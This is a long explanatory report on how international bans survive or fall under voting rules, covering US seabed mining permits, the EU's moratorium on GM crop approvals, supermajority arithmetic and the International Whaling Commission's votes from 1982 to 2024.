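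NOAA changed its regulations on 21 January 2026 so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit together. The subsidiary applied the next day, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). It asked for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific, up from about 25,000 in its 2025 application. Parts of that area overlap sites that the subsidiary's sister companies are exploring under contracts with the Authority.

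No American permit to mine has followed yet. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that NOAA expects to decide on the application by mid-December 2026. That decision is about certification, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), an opinion column that cites the company's filing with the US financial regulator. This fits the process described in the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*, in which NOAA must publish a draft environmental impact statement after certification, take comments and finish the statement before it decides on the permit. The company hopes to have the permit by the end of March 2027.

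Courts may slow this down. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, after NOAA had certified an exploration application from the same company. They argued that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

Many members of the Authority consider mining outside its control a breach of international law. The United States replies that the convention's mining rules are contractual and bind only the states that accepted them. In July the Assembly discussed asking an international tribunal for an advisory opinion on the question, but members could not agree to ask.

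Delay at the Authority probably contributed to this. Japan, China and other members that want mining rules have complained for years about slow progress, and one observer group said in July that many of the challenges to the convention stem from the unfinished rules. A formal pause would have been unlikely to keep The Metals Company in the system, since a pause would have closed the Authority's route to mining altogether.

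### The EU's halt on genetically modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. No law imposed this halt, and the approval procedure favoured the applicants.

Under the main EU law of the time, Directive 90/220, a company applied to one national government. If that government supported the application and no other government objected, the first government could approve the crop for the whole EU. If another government objected, a committee of national officials voted on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. If the committee did not support the proposal, national ministers voted on it. Both votes required a qualified majority, which then meant 62 of 87 weighted votes. If the ministers did not act within three months, the Commission had to adopt the proposal.

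Deadlock among ministers therefore led to approval. In January 1997 the Commission had used this power to approve Ciba-Geigy's insect-resistant maize, although most governments opposed it.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to have new approvals suspended until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing genetically modified products. Together they had 30 votes, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority, so they could prevent the other ministers from approving a crop. However, they could not stop the Commission from approving it three months later.

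The halt lasted because the Commission held back proposals it could have sent to the committee or to ministers. It probably did so to avoid imposing another crop on hostile governments soon after the mad cow disease crisis. France also withheld final consent for two types of oilseed rape that the Commission had approved in 1997.

The new labelling and tracing rules began to apply in April 2004. Ministers deadlocked that month over Bt11, a sweet maize made by Syngenta, and on 19 May the Commission approved it for sale as food. The application fell under the law on novel foods, which had a similar default. Opponents could still deadlock the ministers, but the Commission was now willing to act without the ministers' agreement.

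### What the WTO panel decided

The United States, Canada and Argentina had challenged the halt at the WTO in 2003. The EU replied that there was no moratorium, only applications that were taking a long time. The panel's report, *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), found that the EU had applied a general moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel.

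WTO rules on food safety and on plant and animal health require governments to complete approval procedures without "undue delay", and the panel found breaches of this requirement in 24 of the 27 product applications it examined. It also ruled against bans that six national governments had placed on products the EU had already approved, because the governments had not based the bans on adequate risk assessments.

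The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. It also did not accept scientific uncertainty as a sufficient reason to postpone decisions, because a regulator with doubts can refuse a product or attach conditions. A reasoned refusal of a particular crop might therefore have been easier to defend than leaving the application unanswered, but it would have needed scientific support.

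The ruling did not end the halt, because the Commission had resumed approvals more than two years earlier. The complaint may have added to the pressure on the Commission, but the new labelling rules had also met the five governments' main demand.

### Telling a rule from a delay

Some halts are rules, which last until someone wins a decision to allow the activity, and others are delays, which last only until someone completes an existing procedure. How long a delay lasts depends more on who can move the procedure forward, and what would persuade them to do it, than on how many support the halt. In the EU, the Commission could move it forward. At the Seabed Authority, this takes a company willing to apply, a state willing to sponsor it and a majority of the technical commission.

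Delay can still last for years. The EU's halt lasted more than five years, and the Seabed Authority has not authorised any mining since it began work in 1994. In both cases, those who could have forced a decision had reasons to wait. Those reasons can disappear quickly, for example if metal prices rise or a new official takes over. Supporters of the halt may get no vote on such a change.

Approval by default is easy to miss in a draft treaty because the clause may mention a large majority, which sounds cautious. The warning signs are phrases such as "shall approve unless", "deemed approved" and "if the Council has not acted within". A reader can test the clause by asking what an applicant could lawfully do the day after the deadline if nobody voted. The reader can also check who can start the decision period, which a single state can do at the Seabed Authority, and whether a technical body's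 recommendation changes the default.

A short amendment can fix a rule that grants permission by default. If the Seabed Authority required two thirds of the Council to approve a plan rather than to reject it, and refused any plan on which the Council made no decision, 13 members could block a recommended plan in a vote of all 36, whichever chambers they belonged to. Blocking one in such a vote now takes at least 24 members, including a majority in every chamber.

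## How to count the votes needed to lift a ban

If a ban continues by default, the members who want to end it have to win a vote. How far they are from winning depends on the number of votes for lifting the ban (Y), the number against (N) and the fraction of votes needed to lift it (q). The formulas below assume that only yes and no votes count.

### The missing votes

If lifting a ban requires a share q of the votes, opponents can block it when they hold more than 1 − q. In a hypothetical body of 60 members who all vote, 16 opponents are enough to block it when the threshold is three quarters. If 36 members want to lift the ban and 24 want to keep it, the ban stays, because the 36 have 60 per cent of the votes and need 75 per cent.

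They could recruit new members. If x new members join and all vote yes, there are Y + x yes votes out of Y + N + x. The ban ends when

Y + x ≥ q(Y + N + x)

which rearranges to

x ≥ qN/(1 − q) − Y

Under a three-quarters rule, q/(1 − q) equals 3, so supporters of lifting the ban need three votes for every opponent. With 24 opponents, they need 72 votes. They have 36, so they must recruit 36 new members, which would increase the body from 60 members to 96.

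They could also persuade opponents to change sides, or to abstain or stay at home. The same steps give the numbers:

- Opponents who must switch: q(Y + N) − Y
- Opponents who must abstain or stay away: N − Y(1 − q)/q

Fractions round up. The table gives the results for the invented body.

| Lifting threshold | Votes to lift, if 60 vote | Votes to block | New supporters needed | Or opponents who switch | Or opponents who stay away |
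|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 45 | 16 | 36 | 9 | 12 |
| Two thirds | 40 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Simple majority | 31 | 30 | None | None | None |
| Consensus | No objections | 1 | No number is enough | 24 | 24 |

When lifting a ban takes three quarters of the votes, an opponent who switches sides helps as much as four new supporters, and one who stays away helps as much as three. Campaigners can combine these methods. If four opponents switch, four stay away and eight new supporters join, a vote of 36 to 24 becomes 48 to 16, exactly three quarters.

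Defenders of the ban can also recruit new voters. Under a three-quarters rule, each vote they add against lifting the ban offsets three added in favour, so they have the advantage unless the other side can recruit more than three times as fast.

The formulas work for any proposal that needs a supermajority. The whale sanctuary proposed in 2024 failed, but it would have passed if one opponent had abstained or two more supporters had voted.

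### Absent members and permanent opponents

Some treaties require votes from a set share of all members, so every absence counts as a no. If a fraction a of the members do not vote, a threshold of q of the whole membership becomes q/(1 − a) of the votes cast. In the invented 60-member body, if lifting the ban takes three quarters of all members and 12 stay away, supporters need 45 of the 48 votes cast, or 94 per cent. Supporters cannot win if more than 15 members stay away.

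*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) describes this effect in the European Parliament, which needed an absolute majority of its members to propose certain amendments. An amendment needed two thirds of those voting when a quarter of the members were absent, three quarters when a third were absent, and every vote when half were absent. The Parliament's leaders responded by holding floor votes on Wednesdays and campaigning against absenteeism.

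Members who would never vote to lift the ban also raise the share of the remaining members that a campaign must win. If ten of the 60 members are firm opponents, all 45 votes must come from the other 50, which is 90 per cent of them. If 16 are firm, only 44 possible votes remain, and the campaign cannot succeed without new members or absences. An observer should therefore find out how many of the 24 opponents are firm before treating nine switches as a realistic target.

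### Which rules members cannot change

Ranking members by how strict a rule they prefer helps identify who holds the missing votes, which a count alone does not show.

The economist Duncan Black analysed committees in this way in 1948. He assumed that each member has a favourite point on the line and likes other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Under simple majority voting, the favourite of the median member, who is in the middle of the ranking, then beats any alternative. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) restates this result.

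Under a supermajority rule, a proposal needs more than the median member's support. In *Pivotal Politics*, a study of the US Congress, Krehbiel argues that the pivotal vote on a bill is the one that gives its supporters the supermajority they need to end a filibuster (a delaying debate in the Senate) or override a president's veto. Political scientists call the range of policies between the pivotal members on either side the gridlock interval. Nobody can assemble enough votes to change an existing policy in that range.

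To find the interval in the invented body, number the members from 1, the most lenient, to 60, the strictest. Let each member's number also be the strictness that member prefers, from 1 for hardly any limits to 60 for a complete ban. Under a three-quarters rule:

1. To loosen a rule, its critics need 45 votes. The 45 most lenient members are numbers 1 to 45, and number 45 is the hardest of them to persuade. Members can therefore loosen a rule only if it is stricter than 45.
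2. To tighten a rule, its critics need members 16 to 60, and number 16 is the hardest to persuade. Members can therefore tighten a rule only if it is looser than 16.
3. Any rule from 16 to 45 stays as it is.

In a body of n members where a change takes k votes, the interval runs from member n − k + 1 to member k.

If the existing rule has a strictness of 30 and every member becomes more lenient by the same amount, the members can loosen the rule once the pivotal member prefers a strictness below 30.

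| Votes needed for a change | Rules that members cannot move | Drift before they can loosen a rule at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 (simple majority) | 30 to 31 | More than 1 point |
| 40 (two thirds) | 21 to 40 | More than 10 points |
| 45 (three quarters) | 16 to 45 | More than 15 points |
| 60 (unanimity) | 1 to 60 | More than 30 points |

Opinion rarely shifts so evenly, and changes among members far from the pivot have no effect. Tsebelis gives an example with seven legislators in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter of a 2025 book. Three move to the right of everyone's old position, while the two furthest to the left do not move. If a change takes five of the seven votes, only provisions between the old and new positions of the third legislator from the left become open to change, and they move only as far as the new position. If it takes six votes, nothing can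 change, because it needs the agreement of the second legislator from the left, who has not moved.

A complete ban may easily survive a vote on abolition and still be replaced by a weaker rule. In the invented body, a complete ban sits at the strict end of the line, outside the gridlock interval. It is secure against every possible loosening only if at least 16 members want nothing less than a complete ban, and only member 60 does. A proposal to abolish all limits would fail on a 30 to 30 vote, because members 31 to 60 are closer to a complete ban than to a strictness of 1. But a proposal to reduce the strictness to 31 would pass with exactly 45 votes, since member 45 is 14 points from the new rule and 15 from the ban. The new rule would lie inside the interval, and members who regretted it would need 45 votes to tighten it again.

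The outcome also depends on who drafts the compromise. Member 45 would accept anything from 31 upwards in place of a complete ban. A lenient drafter would propose 31, and a strict one might propose 55. Tsebelis calls the drafter's advantage "agenda control".

Repeated voting can also shift the power to choose the outcome from the median voter to a more extreme one. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, found this by modelling a committee that votes on two options until one reaches the required supermajority, where each delay leaves members worse off. The model suits talks in which members must eventually settle on one of two texts better than it suits a standing ban, which they can leave in place.

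### Veto players

Some treaties require more than one body to agree before members can change a rule. Tsebelis calls any person or group that must agree to a policy change a "veto player". Every member is a veto player under unanimity, while under a three-quarters rule only the assembly as a whole is. If the treaty also requires a scientific committee to approve lifting a ban, the committee is another veto player.

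An extra veto player adds to a ban's protection only if its position lies outside the range of the others' positions. If two veto players prefer strictness levels of 20 and 50, a third that prefers 35 changes nothing, because it would accept any change that both of them favor. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A scientific committee whose members want the same thing as the pivotal governments would therefore add little protection, but a stricter one could block a change that three quarters of the governments wanted.

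In the same chapter, Tsebelis derives two rules that hold whatever the members' positions. Adding a requirement never makes a provision easier to change, and adding an alternative procedure never makes it harder. A ban that members can lift either by a three-quarters vote or by another procedure is therefore no harder to lift than one that they can lift only by a three-quarters vote.

The evidence from real institutions is mixed. Some researchers have found that the formal difficulty of amending a constitution has little or no effect on how often people amend it. Tsebelis, in *Changing the Rules*, disputes this with data from more than 100 democracies, and argues that amendments are rare and minor only where the amendment rules are strict. So a strict rule may be necessary for stability, but it doesn't guarantee stability, because all the members may come to want the same change. This evidence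 comes from national constitutions, though, which citizens usually can't leave as easily as a government can leave a treaty.

### Where the single line misleads

The line works only if members are voting on strictness. A government may instead vote to please an ally or to obtain something unrelated, as Brazil tried to do when it linked the WTO's ban on digital duties to agriculture. A side payment, such as aid or support in another negotiation, can win a vote without changing anyone's opinion of the ban. Side payments are most useful when the vote is near the threshold. In the invented body, a government that wanted the ban lifted would have to win over only nine of the 24 members opposed to lifting it, and it would look for the nine that would ask for the least in return.

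Members with no stake in the activity are often the easiest to win over. A state that would neither carry out the activity nor suffer from it has no strong reason to prefer a strictness of 20 or 50, so its place on the line is a poor guide to how it will vote next time. If nine of the 24 opponents of lifting the ban had no stake, the ban would depend on them, even though its defenders appeared to have eight votes to spare. An observer can allow for this by counting twice, once with these members among the defenders and once with them on the other side.

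Members also can't be placed on a single line when they disagree about several issues at once. A proposal to loosen a ban may cover how much of the activity to allow, who may carry it out and who pays for inspections. Two governments that want the same strictness can differ on the other points, so no single ranking describes them both.

### Voting in circles

When there are several issues, a simple majority may be able to defeat every possible rule, including the one it just adopted. Suppose the 60 members form three blocs of 20 and face three options: keep the ban, allow the activity for coastal states only, or auction permits to everyone.

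| Bloc of 20 | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Ban | Coastal states only | Auction |
| Coastal | Coastal states only | Auction | Ban |
| Distant | Auction | Ban | Coastal states only |

The ban beats the coastal option by 40 votes to 20, because the distant states would rather have no activity than a privilege for others. The coastal option beats the auction, and the auction beats the ban, each by 40 to 20. Members could repeat this cycle indefinitely without changing their preferences. In practice they would probably stop at some point, and the result would depend on the order of the votes.

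A two-thirds rule does not help here, since each winning side has exactly the 40 votes it needs. Raising the threshold to three-quarters helps because no side reaches the required 45 votes, so whichever option is in force stays in force.

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how high the threshold for a change must be to guarantee that at least one option is unbeatable, whatever the members prefer. With T options and n voters, the threshold must exceed (T − 1)n/T votes. For three options and 60 voters, it must exceed 40, so the two-thirds rule in the example is one vote too low. If members instead choose points on m continuous issues, such as a quota and an inspection fee, the threshold must exceed mn/(m + 1) votes. This second result assumes that a member who likes two packages equally well likes a compromise between them at least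 as much.

| Number of issues | Share the threshold must exceed | Votes needed out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 31 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 41 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 46 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 49 |

A three-quarters rule therefore gives a guarantee for two issues but falls one vote short of it for three issues. But Greenberg's result concerns the worst case. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes that case for two issues as three voters at the corners of a triangle. If the existing policy lies anywhere inside the triangle, two of the three voters prefer some point on the side between them.

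A lower threshold is enough to prevent cycles if members' views are more alike. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) showed that a 64 per cent majority rule eliminates all cycles if voters agree enough, which they define by conditions on individual preferences and how those preferences are distributed. In the 1991 paper they showed, under more general conditions, that no proposal can win 64 per cent of the votes against the favourite policy of the mean voter, whose position is the average of all the members' positions. The limit does not rise with the number of issues. In the invented body it comes to 39 votes, which a two-thirds rule already exceeds. A body split into two hostile camps with few members in between would not meet the conditions.

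Cycles may also be uncommon in general. In *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, Balasko and Crès (1997) calculated the share of all possible preference distributions that produce a cycle, and found that cycles become rare once the threshold exceeds 53 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real members' preferences are not random. But Crès and Ünver point out that real disputes often have fewer dimensions than issues, because people who agree on one question tend to agree on others. They cite research on the US Congress in which two dimensions explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in members' votes in every Congress but one. For France's 2005 referendum on the European constitution, they needed three dimensions: left against right, national sovereignty and religion.

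Cycling is therefore a minor danger to a ban that takes three quarters of the votes to lift, but a larger one if a simple majority can lift it. Greenberg's theorem would also hold if the only unbeatable option were a generous quota rather than the ban, so an observer still has to check whether 16 members would reject every compromise on offer.

### The rule for changing the rule

All of these counts assume that the threshold for lifting the ban stays the same. Suppose the invented body needs 45 votes to lift the ban, but that threshold is set in its rules of procedure, which 31 votes can amend. The 36 members who want the ban lifted could first vote to reduce the threshold to a simple majority and then lift the ban by 36 votes to 24, and 31 votes would be enough for both steps.

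California's voters did something similar in 2000. State law required two thirds of those voting to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but voters could change that law by a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which was below both the old threshold and the new one.

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use this case to introduce a general test. They call a voting rule "self-stable" if members would not vote to replace it under the rule itself. If a decision takes s votes, the rule is self-stable when fewer than s members prefer any one alternative rule. If a body uses a separate threshold, S, for changing its voting rule, fewer than S members must prefer any one alternative.

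If changing the threshold takes as many votes as lifting the ban, supporters of lifting cannot get around a high threshold by lowering it first, provided members already know how they will vote on the ban. When both take 45 votes, the 36 supporters of lifting can do neither, because the 24 defenders will also vote against changing the threshold. Barbera and Jackson argue more generally that whenever a proposal lacks the votes to pass, its opponents have the motive and the votes to block a rule change that would let it pass.

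The harder case is when members must choose a voting rule before they know what they will vote on. In Barbera and Jackson's model, each member knows only the probability that it will favour change in a future vote. In one of their examples, four of ten voters are conservatives, who each have a 1 per cent chance of wanting any given change, and the other six are reformers, who each have a 99 per cent chance.

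The reformers want a threshold of four votes for change. If exactly four people support a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so each reformer has about a two-in-three chance of being one of them. If only three support it, that chance is slightly below one half, so a reformer would rather the change failed. By the same reasoning, the conservatives want a threshold of eight.

Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable in this group. If the threshold is five or six, the six reformers have enough votes to lower it to four, so simple majority rule, which takes six votes here, is not self-stable. If the threshold is four, the four conservatives have enough votes to raise it again. At seven or eight, neither group can change it alone.

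Some groups have no self-stable rule at all, and Barbera and Jackson suggest this may be one reason why so many societies set a separate threshold for changing their rules. Black (1987) notes in *The Decisions of a Committee Using a Special Majority* that this threshold is often two thirds, three quarters or four fifths. A separate threshold doesn't always protect the rule, as another of Barbera and Jackson's examples shows. A group of 16 decides ordinary business by simple majority and changes its voting rule by two thirds. Eleven members want a lower threshold, and 11 of 16 is just over two thirds, so they have enough votes to change the rule. If changing the rule takes unanimity instead, simple majority for ordinary business is secure in every possible group.

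The model covers only yes-or-no choices by a fixed set of voters with equal votes, so it cannot predict what a particular treaty body will do. As a precaution, it supports requiring at least as many votes to change the threshold for lifting a ban as to lift the ban itself. The EU's 2003 draft constitution had a clause of this type, which let national leaders switch ministers from unanimity to qualified majority voting only by a unanimous decision.

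Members can get around a protected threshold by using another procedure to reach the same result, as the EU did when it changed its freeze on Russian assets. They can also reinterpret a rule without changing its text. The US Senate's rules require a two-thirds vote to end debate on a rule change, but in November 2013 senators voted 52 to 48 to overturn a ruling by the chair, which let a simple majority end debate on most nominations. Reinterpretation is harder to spot than an open attempt to lower the threshold, such as Japan's in the whaling commission. Anyone checking a ban should therefore find out who interprets the voting rule and how many votes it takes to overrule that person.

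Control over who may vote can matter just as much. Suppose 12 of the 24 opponents in the invented body have not paid their dues. If a simple majority can suspend the votes of members in arrears, the 36 supporters of lifting the ban can suspend those 12 and win by 36 to 12, exactly three quarters. If a simple majority can admit new members, the supporters can admit 36 allies and win by 72 to 24, again three quarters. If any state can join by sending a letter, those allies can join without a vote.

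## How coalitions shift: the whaling commission from 1982 to 2026

The formulas in the previous section treat the voters as fixed. In practice, governments join and leave treaty bodies, fall behind on their dues and change sides, so predicting whether a ban will survive also requires predicting who will vote on it. The whaling commission has an unusually long record, with members fighting over the same ban for more than forty years. Any government can join by formally adhering to the 1946 convention, and each member has one vote.

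### The vote that created the ban

In July 1982 the members added a paragraph to the Schedule that set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 season. They also promised to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider other limits. Changing the zero limit requires three quarters of the votes cast.

Members still disagree about what they adopted. At the 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan argued that the paragraph does not provide for a ban on commercial whaling, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). New Zealand answered complaints that the commission had failed to set catch limits by saying it had set them at zero.

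The 1982 vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Supporters needed 24 of the 32 votes cast for or against, so they had one to spare. If two of the five abstainers had voted no, the ban would have failed with 25 of 34 votes, or 73.5 per cent.

In 1972 the commission had about fifteen members, and they rejected a ten-year halt to commercial whaling that a UN conference had recommended. Thirty-seven members took part in the 1982 vote. The newcomers included Seychelles, India, Costa Rica and St Lucia, none of which had a commercial whaling fleet. Whaling governments complained that environmental groups had recruited some of the new members.

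The 1982 vote was a poor guide to some countries' later positions. Brazil voted against the ban and now campaigns for a new whale sanctuary. St Lucia and Antigua and Barbuda voted for it, but in 2026 they sponsored a resolution meant to reopen the way to commercial whaling.

The promised review took much longer than members had planned. In 1994 the commission endorsed its scientists' method for calculating safe catch limits. But members also wanted a scheme for inspecting and observing the hunts, and in 2007 they recognised that talks on it had reached an impasse. The zero catch limit stayed in the Schedule throughout, because the 1982 paragraph did not say the limit would lapse if the review went unfinished.

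### How the whaling side won a majority in 2006

Over the next two decades the whaling side also recruited new supporters, mostly small or poor states in the Caribbean, West Africa and the Pacific. It was still losing votes at the 2005 meeting, where members rejected Japanese proposals to lift the moratorium, abolish the sanctuary around Antarctica, hold more votes by secret ballot and let coastal communities take 150 minke whales a year.

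A year later, in St Kitts and Nevis, the whaling side won a vote by 33 to 32 to adopt a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary" and asked for the "normalisation" of the commission. Campaigners cited in Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* described it as the whaling side's first majority in a quarter of a century.

The declaration was only a resolution, so it could not change the Schedule. Lifting the ban would have taken three quarters of the votes cast, or 49 of 65, so 16 of the 32 opponents would have had to change sides. In Scoop's *Diplomacy maintains the status quo on whaling*, the Australian senator Rachel Siewert put the target at 53 votes, the number needed if all 70 members voted.

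The majority also failed to hold in votes on practical measures. Siewert noted that Japan lost all four of the other votes that mattered, including new attempts to open the coastal hunt and abolish the Antarctic sanctuary. Some governments were apparently willing to call the ban unnecessary in general terms but not to vote for a hunt. Counting the 33 as votes for lifting the ban would therefore have overestimated the threat to it.

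Japan then tried to build on the result outside the commission. It invited every member to a conference in Tokyo in February 2007, but only 35 countries came. They again recommended secret ballots, which would have made it easier for governments to vote for whaling without offending environmental groups or their own voters. Secret ballots would also have made it harder for anyone who had paid for a government's vote to check how it voted.

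### Whether aid bought the votes

Environmental groups have long accused Japan of buying support in the commission with development aid. Japan has denied this and pointed out that it also gives aid to countries that oppose whaling.

Its partners explain their votes differently. At the 2018 meeting, São Tomé and Príncipe, which had just joined, stressed its economic dependence on the sea. Ghana introduced a resolution on food security, which Antigua and Barbuda, Cambodia and Guinea co-sponsored. Liberia, another new member, objected to "blind adherence" to a halt that members had meant to be temporary. These positions are coherent, since a state that depends on fishing may well worry that other governments will one day treat tuna as they now treat whales.

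Statistical studies give the accusation some support. Andrew Miller and Nives Dolšak in 2007, and Jonathan Strand and John Tuman in 2012, compared Japanese aid with members' votes and found that the two were correlated. But the correlation does not establish that aid changed any votes. Japan may have rewarded governments that already agreed with it, or it may give more to island states with large fisheries for reasons unrelated to whales. Stronger evidence would come from following the same countries over time to see whether their aid rose when they joined the commission or changed sides, though this still wouldn't show whether they would have voted the same way without the aid.

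Japan left the commission in 2019, but its former partners have kept voting much as before. Environmental groups cited in taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* think Japan has assembled an alliance of African and Caribbean states that represents its interests there. Simmonds reports in *Outrage at the meeting of the International Whaling Commission* that when several delegations stayed out of the room in 2022 to prevent a vote, Japan's representative, who had come as an observer, was missing too. This is some evidence that Japan and those delegations coordinate, but it doesn't show that money is involved, because allies in any assembly coordinate.

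A forecast of how a government will vote depends more on how easily its reason for voting could change than on the reason itself. A government that votes for whaling because it receives aid may stop if the aid ends or another donor offers more, while one that votes out of conviction will probably continue without Japan. The coalition has persisted since Japan left the commission in 2019, which is some evidence of conviction, though Japan can still give aid from outside.

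A government can also vote against its public promises. In May 2024 the president of Benin told Brazil's president that he supported the proposed South Atlantic sanctuary. In September Benin's commissioner voted against it, as the French environmental group Robin des Bois complained in *Lima, the review* (2024).

### Japan's attempt to lower the bar in 2018

Japan made its most ambitious attempt to end the ban by a vote at the 2018 meeting, with a package called the "Way Forward". A new Sustainable Whaling Committee would have proposed catch limits for whale populations that the commission's scientists had found healthy. The package would also have changed the convention so that a simple majority could amend the Schedule.

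Japan presented the simple majority rule as a bargain. The rule would have made it easier for Japan to bring back commercial whaling, but Japanese officials pointed out that it would also have let opponents of whaling create their sanctuary in the South Atlantic, according to Digital Journal. Three days before the vote on the package, members had voted 39 to 25 for that sanctuary, short of the three-quarters majority required.

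The conservation side rejected a simple-majority rule, even though it could have used the rule to adopt the sanctuary that week and still had the votes to keep the ban. Opponents objected that the change would resume commercial whaling and entrench the members' differences, and Australia complained that Japan had asked for consensus on a text it had circulated only three months earlier. The events of 2006 also gave them reason to be cautious. A 14-vote majority can disappear if 14 or 15 small states join the commission, and a simple-majority rule would then have let those states set catch limits.

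Supporters replied that the commission was failing at its job. The convention's stated purpose includes the orderly development of the whaling industry, and Norway called the commission dysfunctional for ignoring that purpose. Iceland asked why members should treat whales differently from other animals. Both had a point about the 1946 text. But the same convention lets members set catch limits by a three-quarters vote, so it is hard to call the commission dysfunctional for setting them at zero.

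Japan's package failed by 27 votes to 41, with two abstentions. The table shows how far it was from passing under three rules. Each of the last three columns gives a way to close the gap that would be sufficient on its own.

| Lifting threshold | Votes needed out of 68 | Opponents who switch | New supporters | Opponents who stay away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 35 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Two thirds | 46 | 19 | 55 | 28 |
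| Three quarters | 51 | 24 | 96 | 32 |

Japan could hardly have closed the gap under the existing rule by recruiting new members alone. The commission had 89 members, and 96 of the 104 United Nations members outside it would have had to join and vote with Japan. A mixed strategy would also have been difficult, because Japan would still have needed 26 new supporters if ten opponents had switched sides and another ten had not attended.

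India opposed the package but suggested a two-thirds rule as a compromise. That rule would have reduced the number of new supporters needed from 96 to 55. A simple majority rule would have reduced it to 15, fewer than the number of members whose votes the commission had suspended at the start of that meeting.

Japan could not lower the threshold by winning an ordinary vote, because the three-quarters rule is in the convention's main text rather than the commission's rules of procedure. Governments would have had to amend the treaty. Japan also made the accompanying resolution take effect only if the Schedule changes won a three-quarters majority. This prevented the other side from accepting only the harmless parts of the package, but it also meant that Japan got none of it.

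The day before, members had adopted the Florianópolis Declaration by 40 votes to 27, with four abstentions. It reaffirmed the importance of the moratorium but, like the declaration of 2006, was not legally binding. After losing the vote on its package, Japan said it would reassess its position in the commission, and left the following year.

### When three quarters of the members do agree

Changes to the catch limits can still pass under the three-quarters rule. Two days before rejecting Japan's package, the same meeting approved a Schedule amendment by 58 votes to 7, with five abstentions. It covered whaling by indigenous and local communities in Alaska, Greenland, Chukotka in Russia's far east, and St Vincent and the Grenadines.

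The amendment extended these communities' quotas to 2025. After that, the quotas would renew automatically every six years if circumstances had not changed much and the scientists found that the hunts did not harm the whale stocks. Several Latin American members objected, mainly to the automatic renewal. The four governments rewrote the proposal overnight to give the commission more power to review the hunts, and then won 58 votes, nine more than they needed.

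Japan, Norway and Iceland had backed the proposal, but so had Australia and the EU. The commission's scientists supported it, and it covered named communities and excluded commercial whaling. The first automatic renewal went through without debate in 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024).

A small exception can therefore win votes from governments that would never support general whaling. Japan tried this approach when it asked for a limited catch of minke whales by its coastal communities, but members rejected the request in 2005, 2006, 2012 and 2014. This suggests that many of them cared more about whether a hunt was commercial than about how many whales it would kill.

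### The sanctuary that keeps failing

The three-quarters rule also blocks stricter protection, such as the South Atlantic sanctuary that Brazil, Argentina and other governments first proposed in 1998. Supporters want to protect whales there from any return of whaling and to encourage research and whale-watching. Opponents say scientists have not shown that whales there need a sanctuary, and that creating one contradicts the convention's aim of developing the whaling industry. Norway's delegate called the sanctuary "completely unnecessary" in 2024, according to ThePrint.

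| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of yes and no votes | What supporters lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38 | 24 | 2 | 61% | 9 switches or 34 new supporters |
| 2018 | 39 | 25 | 3 | 61% | 9 switches or 36 new supporters |
| 2024 | 40 | 14 | 3 | 74% | 1 switch or 2 new supporters |

The figures for 2016 are from Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Supporters of the sanctuary gained only one vote between 2018 and 2024, but they came close to winning because the opposition fell from 25 votes to 14. Japan had left the commission. South Korea, which had voted against the sanctuary since 2001, voted for it, and Iceland abstained for the first time, Robin des Bois reported. Other opponents did not vote.

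Some supporters were also missing. Humane Society International's *Bitter disappointment as pro-whaling nations at IWC block South Atlantic whale sanctuary* put the shortfall at "one or two votes". Slovenia and Estonia sent no delegations to the Lima meeting, and Romania had not paid its dues. If any two of the three had joined the other EU states in voting yes, the sanctuary would have passed by 42 votes to 14. It would also have passed if Benin alone had voted as its president had promised.

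But the 2024 result was narrow partly because likely opponents were missing too. Guinea had spoken against the sanctuary in 2018, and Amadou Telivel Diallo, the Guinean who chaired the commission, missed the Lima meeting because he could not get a visa. Antigua and Barbuda complained that other delegates from developing countries had had similar trouble, which left the meeting unbalanced. Supporters would have needed three more votes for each additional opponent, so a few more opponents with visas could easily have outweighed the votes of the missing Europeans.

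### Unpaid dues, empty seats and the quorum

Many member governments don't vote in the commission. Of 89 members in 2018, 75 attended and 70 voted or abstained on Japan's package. Of 88 members in 2024, 68 attended and 57 had the right to vote.

Unpaid contributions account for part of the difference. When the 2018 meeting opened, the commission's executive secretary announced that 16 members had lost their votes over arrears. Some seem to have paid quickly. By the sanctuary vote the next day, seven delegations at the meeting, most of them African, could not vote for this reason, according to La Nación's *Países pro caza de ballenas impidieron crear santuario*.

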